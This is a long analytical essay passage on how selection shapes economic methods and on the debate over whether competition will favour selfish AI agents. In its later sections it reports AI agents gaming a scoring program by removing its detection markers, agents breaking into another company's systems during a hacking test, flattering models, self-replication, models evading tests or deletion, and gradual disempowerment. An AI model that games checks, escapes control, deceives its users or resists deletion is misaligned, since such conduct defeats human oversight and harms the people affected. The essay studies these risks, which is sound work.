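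Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944) made a historical case for a similar view, arguing that Parliament created the English labour market. From 1795, magistrates in many counties topped up low wages from parish funds, on a scale tied to the price of bread. Polanyi thought this prevented a true labour market from forming. Parliament acted against the practice in 1834 and tried to restrict help for able-bodied people to the workhouse. Polanyi called labour, land and money "fictitious commodities", because nobody produces people or nature in order to sell them. He wrote that "laissez-faire was planned" and saw the factory laws that followed as piecemeal reactions to the harm it did.

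Some of this history is now in doubt. Mark Blaug argued in 1963 that the wage subsidies did much less damage than the commissioners of 1834 had claimed, and Polanyi relied on their report. But the argument about methods depends only on the weaker claim that relief rules affect wages. A subsidy lets a farmer pay lower wages, and a right to relief without work lets a labourer hold out for higher ones. Either can change whether a threshing machine is worth buying.

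Polanyi's history doesn't show that legislators choose which methods survive, because they made the rules mostly without foreseeing which methods those rules would favour. The members of Parliament who voted for the new Poor Law were thinking about parish taxes and idleness, and few can have considered how it would affect the use of threshing machines.

The rules that decide which methods survive differ from one industry to another. Nelson and Winter introduced the term "selection environment" in a 1977 article, *In Search of Useful Theory of Innovation*, to describe these differences. It covers how the users of a method weigh its costs and benefits, what customers and regulators will accept, how profit turns into growth, and how easily others can learn of a success and copy it. For example, a farmer drops a seed that doesn't pay, while a hospital may keep an expensive scanner because its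 doctors think it helps patients and an insurer covers the bill.

The deregulation of American airlines shows how a government can change which methods survive in an industry. Until 1978 a federal board controlled fares on flights between states. Since airlines couldn't win passengers by charging less, they competed with more frequent flights and better meals. Southwest, which at first flew only within Texas and so escaped the board's control, did well with low fares and few frills. After Congress abolished the controls, low-fare airlines could expand across the country. Their way of running an airline, which had been viable only within a state, became viable nearly everywhere without any change in the planes.

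### Sen on adjusting the world

In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, a 1992 essay in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen objected to treating fitness as a measure of progress, partly because fitness depends on the environment, just as the wage determines whether method A or method B is cheaper. Even within one environment, there may be no overall winner. In tennis, one player may beat a second who beats a third, but lose to the third.

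His more important objection was that people who judge progress by fitness take the environment as given. His example was the thinning of the ozone layer. If nobody did anything about it, people whose genes made them less vulnerable to radiation would probably survive better and become more common. By the standard of fitness, this would be an improvement, but people who value their lives would rather stop the thinning.

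In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, including the gases then used in most refrigerators. The treaty changed the selection pressures on manufacturers as well as on people's genes. Companies could not go on making refrigerator designs that had been cheap and reliable.

Sen thought the habit of overlooking the environment went back to Thomas Malthus, the clergyman and economist from whom Darwin took part of his theory. Malthus opposed hospitals for abandoned babies and poor relief linked to family size. He regarded the misery of the poor as a natural process that relief would only make worse. Polanyi's history suggests that part of what Malthus called natural was a product of English law.

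In a letter to the magazine, the engineer Adrian Bowyer replied that evolution has let people analyse selection but can't let them opt out of it. He gave much the same conditions for selection as Lewontin. Bowyer is right that plans for changing the environment are themselves subject to selection, since a treaty that governments won't sign has no effect. But Sen's argument requires only that some of those subject to selection can change their environment. Whether their changes last is a separate question, and two accounts of competition between societies suggest that many won't.

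### Hayek's order without a single end

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in a 1968 paper (put online by the Institute of Economic Affairs, 2016) that the word "economy" covers two different things. A household or company arranges its resources to serve one ranked list of ends, while the market that connects them has no such list. Hayek proposed calling the market a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb meaning both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend. A baker saving for a wedding and a miller saving for a boat can trade without agreeing about either. Since nobody knows everyone's ends, Hayek argued, nobody can judge a market by how well it achieves them in total.

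On this view, the market as a whole has no end, so profit is not its end. Hayek still credited competition with a "more modest aim", that whatever people produce is made at the lowest possible cost. But in the bakery example, the cheapest method depends on whether the wage is above or below $6.67.

He answered that prices should form under general rules, such as those of property and contract, which apply to everyone and serve no particular person's purpose. He objected to setting a price to raise some group's income, but accepted that government could guarantee a minimum income outside the market. Suppose the state tops up a baker's pay from $5 to $8 out of general taxes. As long as this doesn't change how much people want to work, employers still pay $5 and method A is still cheaper. A minimum wage of $8 would give the same hourly income to bakers who kept their jobs, but each batch would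 need only a quarter of the labour.

Hayek's distinction is useful because it separates laws that help people from laws that also change which methods survive. But his general rules, which leave people free to pursue different ends, can still favour some methods over others. A ban on night work, for example, applies to every employer and serves no particular baker, yet it favours ovens that can run unattended.

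### Selection among rules

Hayek thought that, for the most part, people did not design the rules that determine which methods survive. He traced human values to genes, deliberate design and cultural evolution, and thought most people underrate the last, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' (2026) guide to his *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. People kept promises and respected property long before they could say why this was useful. Hayek wrote in 1968 that such practices prevailed because they produced "a more viable order" than those of competing groups. He thought people could improve the rules gradually but didn't know enough to redesign them wholesale.

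If this is correct, the outcome in the wage example still depends on selection, because the law determines which method survives and competition among groups determines which laws survive.

Hayek did not make clear how that competition works. A group's rules might spread because outsiders copy them, because the group attracts migrants, because it has more children or because it conquers its neighbours, and each route would favour different rules. *The Evolution of the Market* suggests that selection may act on the rules themselves rather than on groups. Traders who give honest weight may win more customers, and the rule can then spread from trader to trader. Paying taxes for a common defence helps the group but costs each payer, so a society needs a way to punish people who don't pay. Otherwise the rule could disappear from within the group, as cooperators can in a firm with saboteurs.

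It is also unclear whether the process favours the rules Hayek admired. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that the morality of market societies is in some ways bad for a group's survival, and that Hayek underestimated tribal loyalties. Birth rates support the objection, because Hayek counted population growth as a sign that a group's rules were working, and women in most rich market societies now have fewer than two children on average.

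The evidence from failed societies is hard to use. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek wrote that "we can't have any morals we like or dream of", because a moral system has to be able to sustain a working society. Some moral systems would surely fail this test, such as one that forbade farming. But he added that we can't observe such systems because societies that try them soon disappear, so we have no count of the failures, as with Alchian's long-lived firms.

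*The Evolution of the Market* also points out that an evolutionary explanation of the market doesn't show that people ought not to interfere with it. Interference has survived and spread too. New Zealand passed the first national minimum wage law in 1894, and according to the International Labour Organization, more than nine in ten of its member countries now have minimum wages. If a rule's survival and spread count in its favour, they count in favour of minimum wages. Hayek could answer that minimum wages spread because organized groups demanded them. That may be so, but then he is judging them by a standard other than survival.

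### Competition between societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a version of the argument that doesn't claim that surviving rules are good. *On Technological Determinism* (2015) defends the unfashionable idea that technology has a direction that people don't fully control. Individuals and governments make all the decisions, but military and economic competition between societies limits which decisions last. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism". A country can pass any wage law it likes, but if the law leaves it much poorer or weaker than its rivals, it will eventually have to copy them or lose out to them.

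Japan's history fits this account well. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. In the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa family ended the civil wars, and in the 1630s it cut off most contact with foreigners. Gun-making declined, and for two hundred years the samurai, the hereditary warriors, kept their status and their swords. American warships arrived in 1853. By 1877 a new government had built a railway, drafted commoners into a modern army and banned the samurai from wearing swords in public. Japan was still independent, and its leaders had copied foreign methods to keep it so.

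Dafoe accepted that society often shapes technology, and thought that how far it does so depends mainly on the scale at which one looks. Someone who studies one town or one decade will mostly see people arguing, bargaining and choosing, while someone who studies many countries over centuries will see more of them converge. His mechanism also requires intense competition and a method that makes a real difference to wealth or power.

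A minimum wage probably doesn't slow growth enough for competition between societies to rule it out. If a law cuts a country's growth from 2 percent a year to 1.9, after fifty years the country is about 5 percent poorer than it would have been, which is too little to tempt an invader or to make voters envy their neighbours. If a policy cuts growth from 2 percent to 1, the country is 39 percent poorer after fifty years, and people will notice. So competition between societies might well force a country to industrialize and still leave it free to choose between methods that have similar effects on growth.

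### States that are few, cooperate or have protectors

There are only about two hundred countries, and they rarely disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* (2007) that half of the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist. That averages roughly one country in 280 each year, whereas about half of new American businesses close within five years. Since 1945 disappearances have become even rarer. Fazal also found that countries lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, as Poland did in the eighteenth century. So a country's survival depends partly on its location, as a shop's does.

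So few states fail, and countries differ in so many ways, that the loss of weak states can hardly separate good wage laws from bad ones. Selection would have to happen mostly through copying. But governments choose whom to copy, so their aims again affect which laws spread. A government that wants full employment may copy a different law from the same successful neighbour than one that wants high exports.

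War may also become a weaker test as countries industrialize. Castelli (2016) used World Bank data on the structure of national economies and found that more industrialized states were less likely to be involved in fatal military conflicts, whether or not they were democratic or capitalist. The study is exploratory, and a state may stay out of wars because it has copied its rivals' weapons, in which case the threat of war still shapes what it does. But if industry does make states more peaceful, military competition would weaken as it spread industry.

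States can also agree not to compete on some point. The International Labour Organization was founded in 1919 partly because, according to its constitution, a country that fails to adopt humane working conditions makes it harder for others to adopt them. In the bakery example, a country with a wage of $8 might lose customers to a neighbour that still pays $5 and sells a batch for $30. If both adopt $8, neither gains an advantage from lower wages. Similarly, AI developers who want to slow a race among themselves need some assurance that their rivals will also slow down.

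Some of these agreements work. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave them a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Cooperation seems most likely to hold off competition where cheating is visible and brings little gain.

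A powerful ally can protect a country's economic system for decades, even if that system performs much worse than its rivals. East and West Germany began with similar people and technology and adopted different economic systems, as did North and South Korea. West Germany and South Korea became much richer. East Germany disappeared in 1990, soon after the Soviet Union stopped propping up its government. North Korea, which has kept Chinese support and built nuclear weapons, still exists, although average income in South Korea is now more than twenty times as high.

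### Firms that change the test

Firms can try to change the rules they compete under. Madsen Pirie, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that biological evolution, science and markets all work by trial and error, but he sees a danger only where the competitors have purposes. "A mutation cannot lobby the environment," he writes, while a failing firm can ask the government for subsidies, tariffs or licensing rules that keep its rivals out.

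A company that uses method B when the wage is $5 and a batch sells for $30 loses $5 on each batch. It could replace its machines, or it could campaign for a minimum wage of $8. The law would raise the company's costs from $35 to $38 a batch, but its rivals' costs from $30 to $42. The company would be acting like Schaffer's spiteful firm, though it could truthfully say that it was campaigning for better pay.

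In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which the United States Supreme Court decided in 1965, a small Tennessee coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large, mechanized coal producers had agreed on high wages to drive small mines out of business. It also alleged that they had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. The union denied that there was a conspiracy. The Court held that competitors who jointly lobby officials don't break antitrust law by doing so, even if they intend to eliminate competition.

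Organisms also change the environment that selects them. A beaver's dam creates a pond, and the pond affects which beavers do well. But the dam still has to hold back water, and the beaver can't change that requirement. A company with a costly method can sometimes get its rivals' cheaper method banned, because people write the rules and the company can work out which methods the rules favor and whom to ask to change them.

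Hayek was as worried about this as Pirie is. He thought that legislatures with unlimited powers would inevitably give in to large organized groups, and that the more a government could hand out, the harder such groups would press it. In his 1968 paper he proposed that a separate assembly, rather than ordinary politicians, should make general rules. People would vote for it once in their lives, at about the age of forty, choosing members of their own generation who would serve for fifteen years and could not be re-elected. The assembly would make only general rules, a second assembly would run the government under those rules, and a court would strike down any rule that gave particular groups a privilege.

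Hayek distrusted deliberately designed institutions, yet he proposed an elaborate one. The limits he set on the market would affect what developed within it, although he could say that he was designing only the limits. His court also might not stop the company that uses method B. "No employer may pay less than $8 an hour" looks like a general rule because it names no group, applies to everyone and covers an unlimited number of future cases. To recognize it as a privilege, the judges would have to ask how it affects bakeries that use method A, but Hayek wanted them to judge laws by their form, not their results.

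## Whether AI systems are under natural selection

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, might help their own kind spread, because they can plan, persuade people and copy files. An oven does nothing to help its own kind spread, although its maker can campaign for a law that bans rivals' ovens. Since 2023 a handful of researchers have debated whether these abilities of AI agents mean that competition will make machines that look after themselves at people's expense widespread.

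### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers manage to build unselfish ones.

"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the premise that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, because an army and an advertising agency want different agents. Later versions resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt existing models and reuse designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch. Some agents spread more than others because they are cheaper or more accurate.

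AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but that doesn't show much by itself. Hendrycks notes that musical genres, legal systems and car designs also meet them, and nobody expects those to seize power. He points out that many such things aren't agents and that many can't exist without people. So the danger has to come from what selection does to agents in particular.

Hendrycks next argues that competition makes companies and governments deploy the most effective agents they can get. He expects people to check an agent's work at first, drop the checks to save money after months without a correction, and then give the agent vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Organizations that hold back would lose ground to competitors. He thinks the trend is already visible. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers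 could inspect, whereas today's language models have abilities that their makers discover only after release.

The last premise is that selection among effective agents favours selfish traits. Hendrycks compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". He argues that the second will generally do better because it has more options. Similarly, a company is more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off than one that has become part of its daily operations.

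How much an agent gains by cheating depends on how often its owners catch it. Suppose companies copy agents in proportion to what they earn and scrap any agent they catch breaking the law. An agent that always obeys the law earns $100 a month, and one that breaks it when profitable earns $110. If companies catch 5 percent of the lawbreakers each month, the lawbreakers earn an average of $104.50 and grow from 1 percent of all agents to half in about nine years. If companies catch more than one in eleven a month, the lawbreakers die out. Customers may also pay extra for an agent that can't cheat them, which would make having fewer options an advantage.

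Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. He says an AI system that takes over a worker's job is often selfish in this sense. By this definition, the combine harvester was selfish too, since it took over farm workers' jobs. The broad definition makes it easy to show that selection favours selfishness, since whatever spreads has usually done something that helped it to spread. But it also makes the conclusion less alarming, because the machines people fear would be selfish in a narrower sense, for example by resisting anyone who tries to switch them off.

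One objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the selection is artificial, like the breeding of racehorses. Hendrycks answers in an appendix that competition forces most of these choices. He writes that breeding an AI system to make it more competitive "is easily interpreted as natural selection". On this view, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

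### More and less Darwinian

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that a process can meet these minimal conditions and still have little in common with evolution in the wild.

They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith, who places populations along several scales, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Bacteria in a hospital are close to the textbook case of natural selection on most of these scales. Empires are further from it because they grow without distinct births, and so are most computer viruses because they multiply without varying.

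Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are also a marginal case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated models, so lines of descent get tangled. New versions can differ from old ones by large, planned leaps. Most importantly, people with some understanding of the systems decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich also think Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection": Lewontin's broad one to argue that AI systems are under selection, and a narrower one, blind selection in the wild, to argue that selection produces selfish creatures.

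This criticism succeeds. The evidence that evolution makes animals selfish comes from lions and cuckoos, whose reproduction nobody controlled. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, many house cats are only partly domesticated because they choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich conclude that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself.

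They add that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. If an army keeps whichever systems are best at killing, those systems are domesticated in the technical sense, as fighting dogs are.

Boudry and Friederich's argument also does not cover a system that has hidden motives from the start. If an AI system already wants to survive and understands how people select it, it might behave well until it can escape. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a flaw in training could supply the initial motive and selection could then preserve it. Both accept that people would take little comfort from learning that natural selection was not the cause.

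### What the breeders reward

Knowing that people control copying doesn't tell us which traits will spread, as egg farming shows. If breeders pick the individual hens that lay the most eggs, and the hens live several to a cage, some of the hens they pick may be bullies that peck their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead bred from whole cages that did well as groups. Yearly deaths in his line fell from 68 percent in the second generation to about 9 percent in the fourth. People controlled every mating under both methods, but the birds' temper depended on what the breeders measured.

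Both sides cite aviation. Hendrycks notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years, and credits the regulator, which approves each new aircraft design before it enters service. Boudry and Friederich argue from the same industry that competition need not erode safety, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and airlines therefore compete on their safety records. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that helped bankrupt it. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case about nuclear power, which has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy.

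Air travel is safe partly because the people who buy the tickets risk dying in a crash themselves. Buyers have much less reason to avoid an AI agent that misleads a regulator or a competitor's customers, because the harm falls on other people. Commuters had similarly little reason to avoid producing smog. Boudry and Friederich include regulation and liability laws among the pressures that make a technology safe, and those laws would have to provide most of the protection for third parties. They also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings so poorly.

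Hendrycks and his critics agree that, for now, people are the ones copying AI systems. Their dispute is therefore about what buyers and developers reward, and whether they can tell when they are getting something else. In his remark about breeding for competitiveness, Hendrycks is right that rivalry limits developers' choices, but the remark doesn't show that selfish agents are more competitive. Whether they are depends on customers, courts and inspectors, and could differ between a hospital and an army.

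Users have already rewarded a trait that developers did not want. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users excessively. The company withdrew it within days. It said it had begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, users who had grown attached to the model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would protect AI systems they were emotionally attached to. But OpenAI still controlled whether the model was copied or deleted, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

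### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

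The distinction nearly matches Boudry and Friederich's, but Müller and his colleagues are less confident in the breeders. Farmers selected cattle for milk and meat, which did not make the animals better at escaping. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which people rely on to keep control of everything else. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

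In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that although programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster, they are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence. Somebody has to program it, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

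He is right that ability doesn't supply a motive, but the chess example proves little, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write and run code has many more ways to get a high score, including some that involve evading the people who set the test. It can use these methods without wanting anything beyond the score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. Müller and his colleagues discuss it as a step towards an ecosystem. The system picks an agent, has a language model rewrite that agent's code, tests the result on programming problems and adds working versions to the archive. Over many rounds, the best agent's success rate on one set of problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. Boudry correctly points out that people chose the problems, so this is breeding rather than natural selection. But human control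 over which agents reproduced did not prevent cheating. When the researchers used the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool, one agent scored well by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The break-in doesn't show that the line between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed, as a reader of one of Boudry's essays claimed, because a company ran the agents and people had set the test. But it shows that breeding AI for a harmless-looking score can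 produce agents that attack other people's computers.

Müller and his colleagues also doubt that a market with many selectors can be called a "breeder". Developers may select for obedience, but after release, websites select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that medieval farmers and dog owners also made their choices separately, and that breeders with different tastes change a species in different ways. On this view, a criminal who improves a hacking program is breeding it for his own purposes, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

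This supports the word "domestication" but makes it less reassuring, since cigarettes kill people even though they were deliberately designed. Having many breeders also makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI ran its model on its own servers, so it could withdraw the update that made the model flatter users. But when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall every copy.

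### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which argued that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) held that even breeding can go wrong. It argued that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only "phenotypically", by what they do and not how they work, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters.

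Testing can miss rare failures that will appear once a model is widely used. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if customers then give it a million tasks, it will fail about a hundred times. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, and the tests would have to resemble real use. A system that can detect when it is being tested could pass all of them and still fail in use.

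Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, since for most of history they knew nothing about genes. He is right, but the comparison also supports his opponents. Breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made excellent crisps, then had to withdraw it a few years later because it contained too much of a natural poison. Boudry and Friederich mention such poisonous crops themselves. A similar fault in a model that millions of people use for many different tasks would be a bigger problem.

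The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and his colleagues think that a capacity for deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it came from evolution or from training. Boudry replies that a moth's false markings count as deception because the moth's genes become more common if the trick works. He argues that the same is not true of a language model, because its spread after release does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. When a model produces a lie, it is continuing a story in which a lie fits. *Instrumental succession* also argues, more broadly, that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes it will behave like a living thing, even though it was engineered rather than evolved.

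Boudry's claim about the lack of a stake is too strong. GPT-4o's flattery spread because users rewarded it, and users can also give a good rating to a false answer that sounds convincing. The next round of training then strengthens whatever in the model produced the answer. Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems fighting to survive. But genes don't fight to survive either, and Boudry thinks their success in being copied is enough to give them interests.

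Müller and his colleagues also argue that when experts think society might collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this rule ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from burning coal and gas. The rule is too strict to apply generally, since almost everything worries some expert. But the disagreement matters little here, because Boudry supports one of their main proposals, a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

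### What successor models inherit

The word "selection" can hide the fact that developers also change models between one version and the next. An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970, and that Hendrycks relies on, separates the two effects:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of a trait a version has, w is how widely its successors spread, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov, is positive when versions with more of the trait have more successful successors. Δz is the difference in the trait between a version and its successors, and E is the average over all versions. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures changes in transmission, including those developers make on purpose.

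Suppose two models each have half the market. One misleads its users in 2 percent of its answers and the other in 4 percent. Users slightly prefer the second, so its successor gets 60 percent of the market. If the successors mislead users as often as their predecessors did, the average rate of misleading answers rises from 3 to 3.2 percent, so selection has favoured deception. If both developers instead notice the problem and train the successors to mislead half as often, the average falls from 3 to 1.6 percent, because selection raises it by 0.2 points and retraining lowers it by 1.6.

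Hendrycks and Boudry can both be right, because they describe different effects. Hendrycks argues that the market rewards some bad traits. Boudry argues that laboratories respond to deception by retraining their models, and cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart's finding that newer models score better on tests of whether they behave as intended. Retraining can outweigh selection if developers notice a bad trait and want to remove it. They have less reason to remove a trait that pleases customers, and they can't remove one that their tests miss.

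*Adapting the Process of Adaptation (2026)* makes a similar division. It calls selection among existing models "Darwinian" and the inheritance of learned improvements "Lamarckian", after the naturalist who thought animals pass on what they acquire during their lives. It adds "agent-directed" evolution, in which AI agents decide where to search for improvements. The changes between versions would then reflect what the agents look for, so developers could no longer count on retraining to work against the market.

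One version can also pass on something other than a model's weights to the next. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved prompts, the written instructions that a model follows.

Models can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write long lists containing only numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the lists, and it came to prefer owls too. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. Companies often train a new model on the output of a related one, so a developer could pass on a trait without noticing it, even after reading all the training data.

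### Copies without permission

Boudry and Friederich concede that blind selection could begin if AI systems became feral, copying themselves without supervision as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. After many generations, it might well produce the systems Hendrycks fears, which would resist being switched off. Control over copying would then matter most, because nobody would be choosing what to reward or retraining the next version.

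In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems they tested could set up a working copy of themselves, some without being explicitly told to. Müller and his colleagues cite this result along with a 2026 study in which models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it makes an uncontrolled ecosystem possible.

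To evolve, AI systems would have to do much more than make one copy in a laboratory. The copies would have to buy or steal enough computer time to make more copies. They would also have to differ in ways that they pass on, and perfect digital copies are identical. To create such differences, an agent could rewrite its own instructions or retrain itself, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most attempts at unsupervised self-improvement soon stop making progress.

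If a population of such agents became established, it would be hard to remove, because any imperfect attempt to delete the agents would favour those best at evading deletion. Suppose a million copies are running, and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it hide. A sweep that deletes 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second sweep leaves about 167,000 copies, nearly all of them hidden. Müller and his colleagues compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics, and conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems has to be complete.

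Boudry expects feral AI systems to appear eventually, but not to cause a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without disabling every computer, and parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. He thinks people will use domesticated AI systems to hunt the feral ones. Another of his readers adds that escaped AI systems would be feral, not wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are less dangerous than wolves, because their ancestors lived with people. These are reasons to expect less danger at first, but the sweep example suggests that any initial tameness would last only as long as it didn't hurt the agents.

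Boudry and Friederich also doubt that very intelligent AI systems would submit to blind selection, since they could design their own successors. A single system might avoid selection this way. If there were many, planning would make the changes between generations less random, but each system would still have to match its rivals, as Marx's factory owners did.

Regulators who wanted to prevent this would need to know when a system was getting close. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say governments can't act on it until someone makes it measurable. Lewontin's conditions suggest what to measure. An inspector could check whether an agent can start copies of itself, whether the copies differ in lasting ways, and whether the more successful ones make more copies. The inspector would also have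 to find out whether anyone could still delete them all.

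## What competition does to AI agents and their developers

People still decide which AI systems get copied, but the companies and governments that make these decisions compete with one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if no AI system rebels, competition could push them to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until the economy pursues ends that nobody chose.

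### Handing over the decisions

Kulveit and colleagues think markets and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. A coffee company needs farmers, drivers and baristas, who spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, wages have been about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting. But a strike works only if the company needs the strikers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think.

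If AI can do the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why institutions would let this happen. Companies that have people check every decision would be slower than rivals that don't. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of running it, while a human expert needs years of training. As people expect AI to take over a job, fewer train for it, which makes the AI more necessary. Companies that get rich this way can lobby against attempts to stop them.

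In the milder outcome, people may live well on dividends or state payments while most economic activity serves what Kulveit and colleagues call "human-irrelevant goals". In the harsher outcome, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which companies automate their management one after another, and the automated ones grow fastest. These companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to stay alive. For example, a mine can sell ore to a maker of digging machines that sells its machines back to the mine, and both can grow without making anything people use. Critch argues that replacing any one company's managers, or its AI, would hardly change the result, because another company would take its place.

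### Where the argument could fail

Losing wages doesn't by itself stop an economy from serving human ends. Suppose a town has 100 people, ten of whom own all the businesses. The town earns $100,000 a day, of which $60,000 is wages, shared equally, and $40,000 is profit. The 90 people who own nothing earn $54,000, more than half of the total. If machines take over all the work, the ten owners get all the income. The other 90 lose nearly all their influence, but the businesses still serve human ends because they make what the owners want.

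If nobody is choosing what the companies pursue, their owners must have lost control too. That could happen because a business grows more slowly when its owner takes money out or stops to check its decisions than a rival whose owner leaves it alone. Similarly, in Dutta and Radner's model, the firms that last hold back money their owners would rather have. Christiano's copying argument suggests that owners can let their companies grow as fast as anyone's and collect later, but that works only if the AI managers still obey them then.

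The evidence on firms suggests that competition would do all this slowly, since better firms often fail to outgrow worse ones. But AI may remove some of the obstacles to growth. The textile owners near Mumbai could expand only if they had enough trusted relatives to manage the business, while an owner who trusts AI managers can use as many as he can pay for.

Laws create some of the pressure to automate. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, so a worker paid $50,000 costs $53,825. An AI agent that does the same job for $52,000 is cheaper for the employer, even though it uses more resources. Kulveit and colleagues list this kind of gap among the forces behind automation, and it is probably the easiest of them for a legislature to remove.

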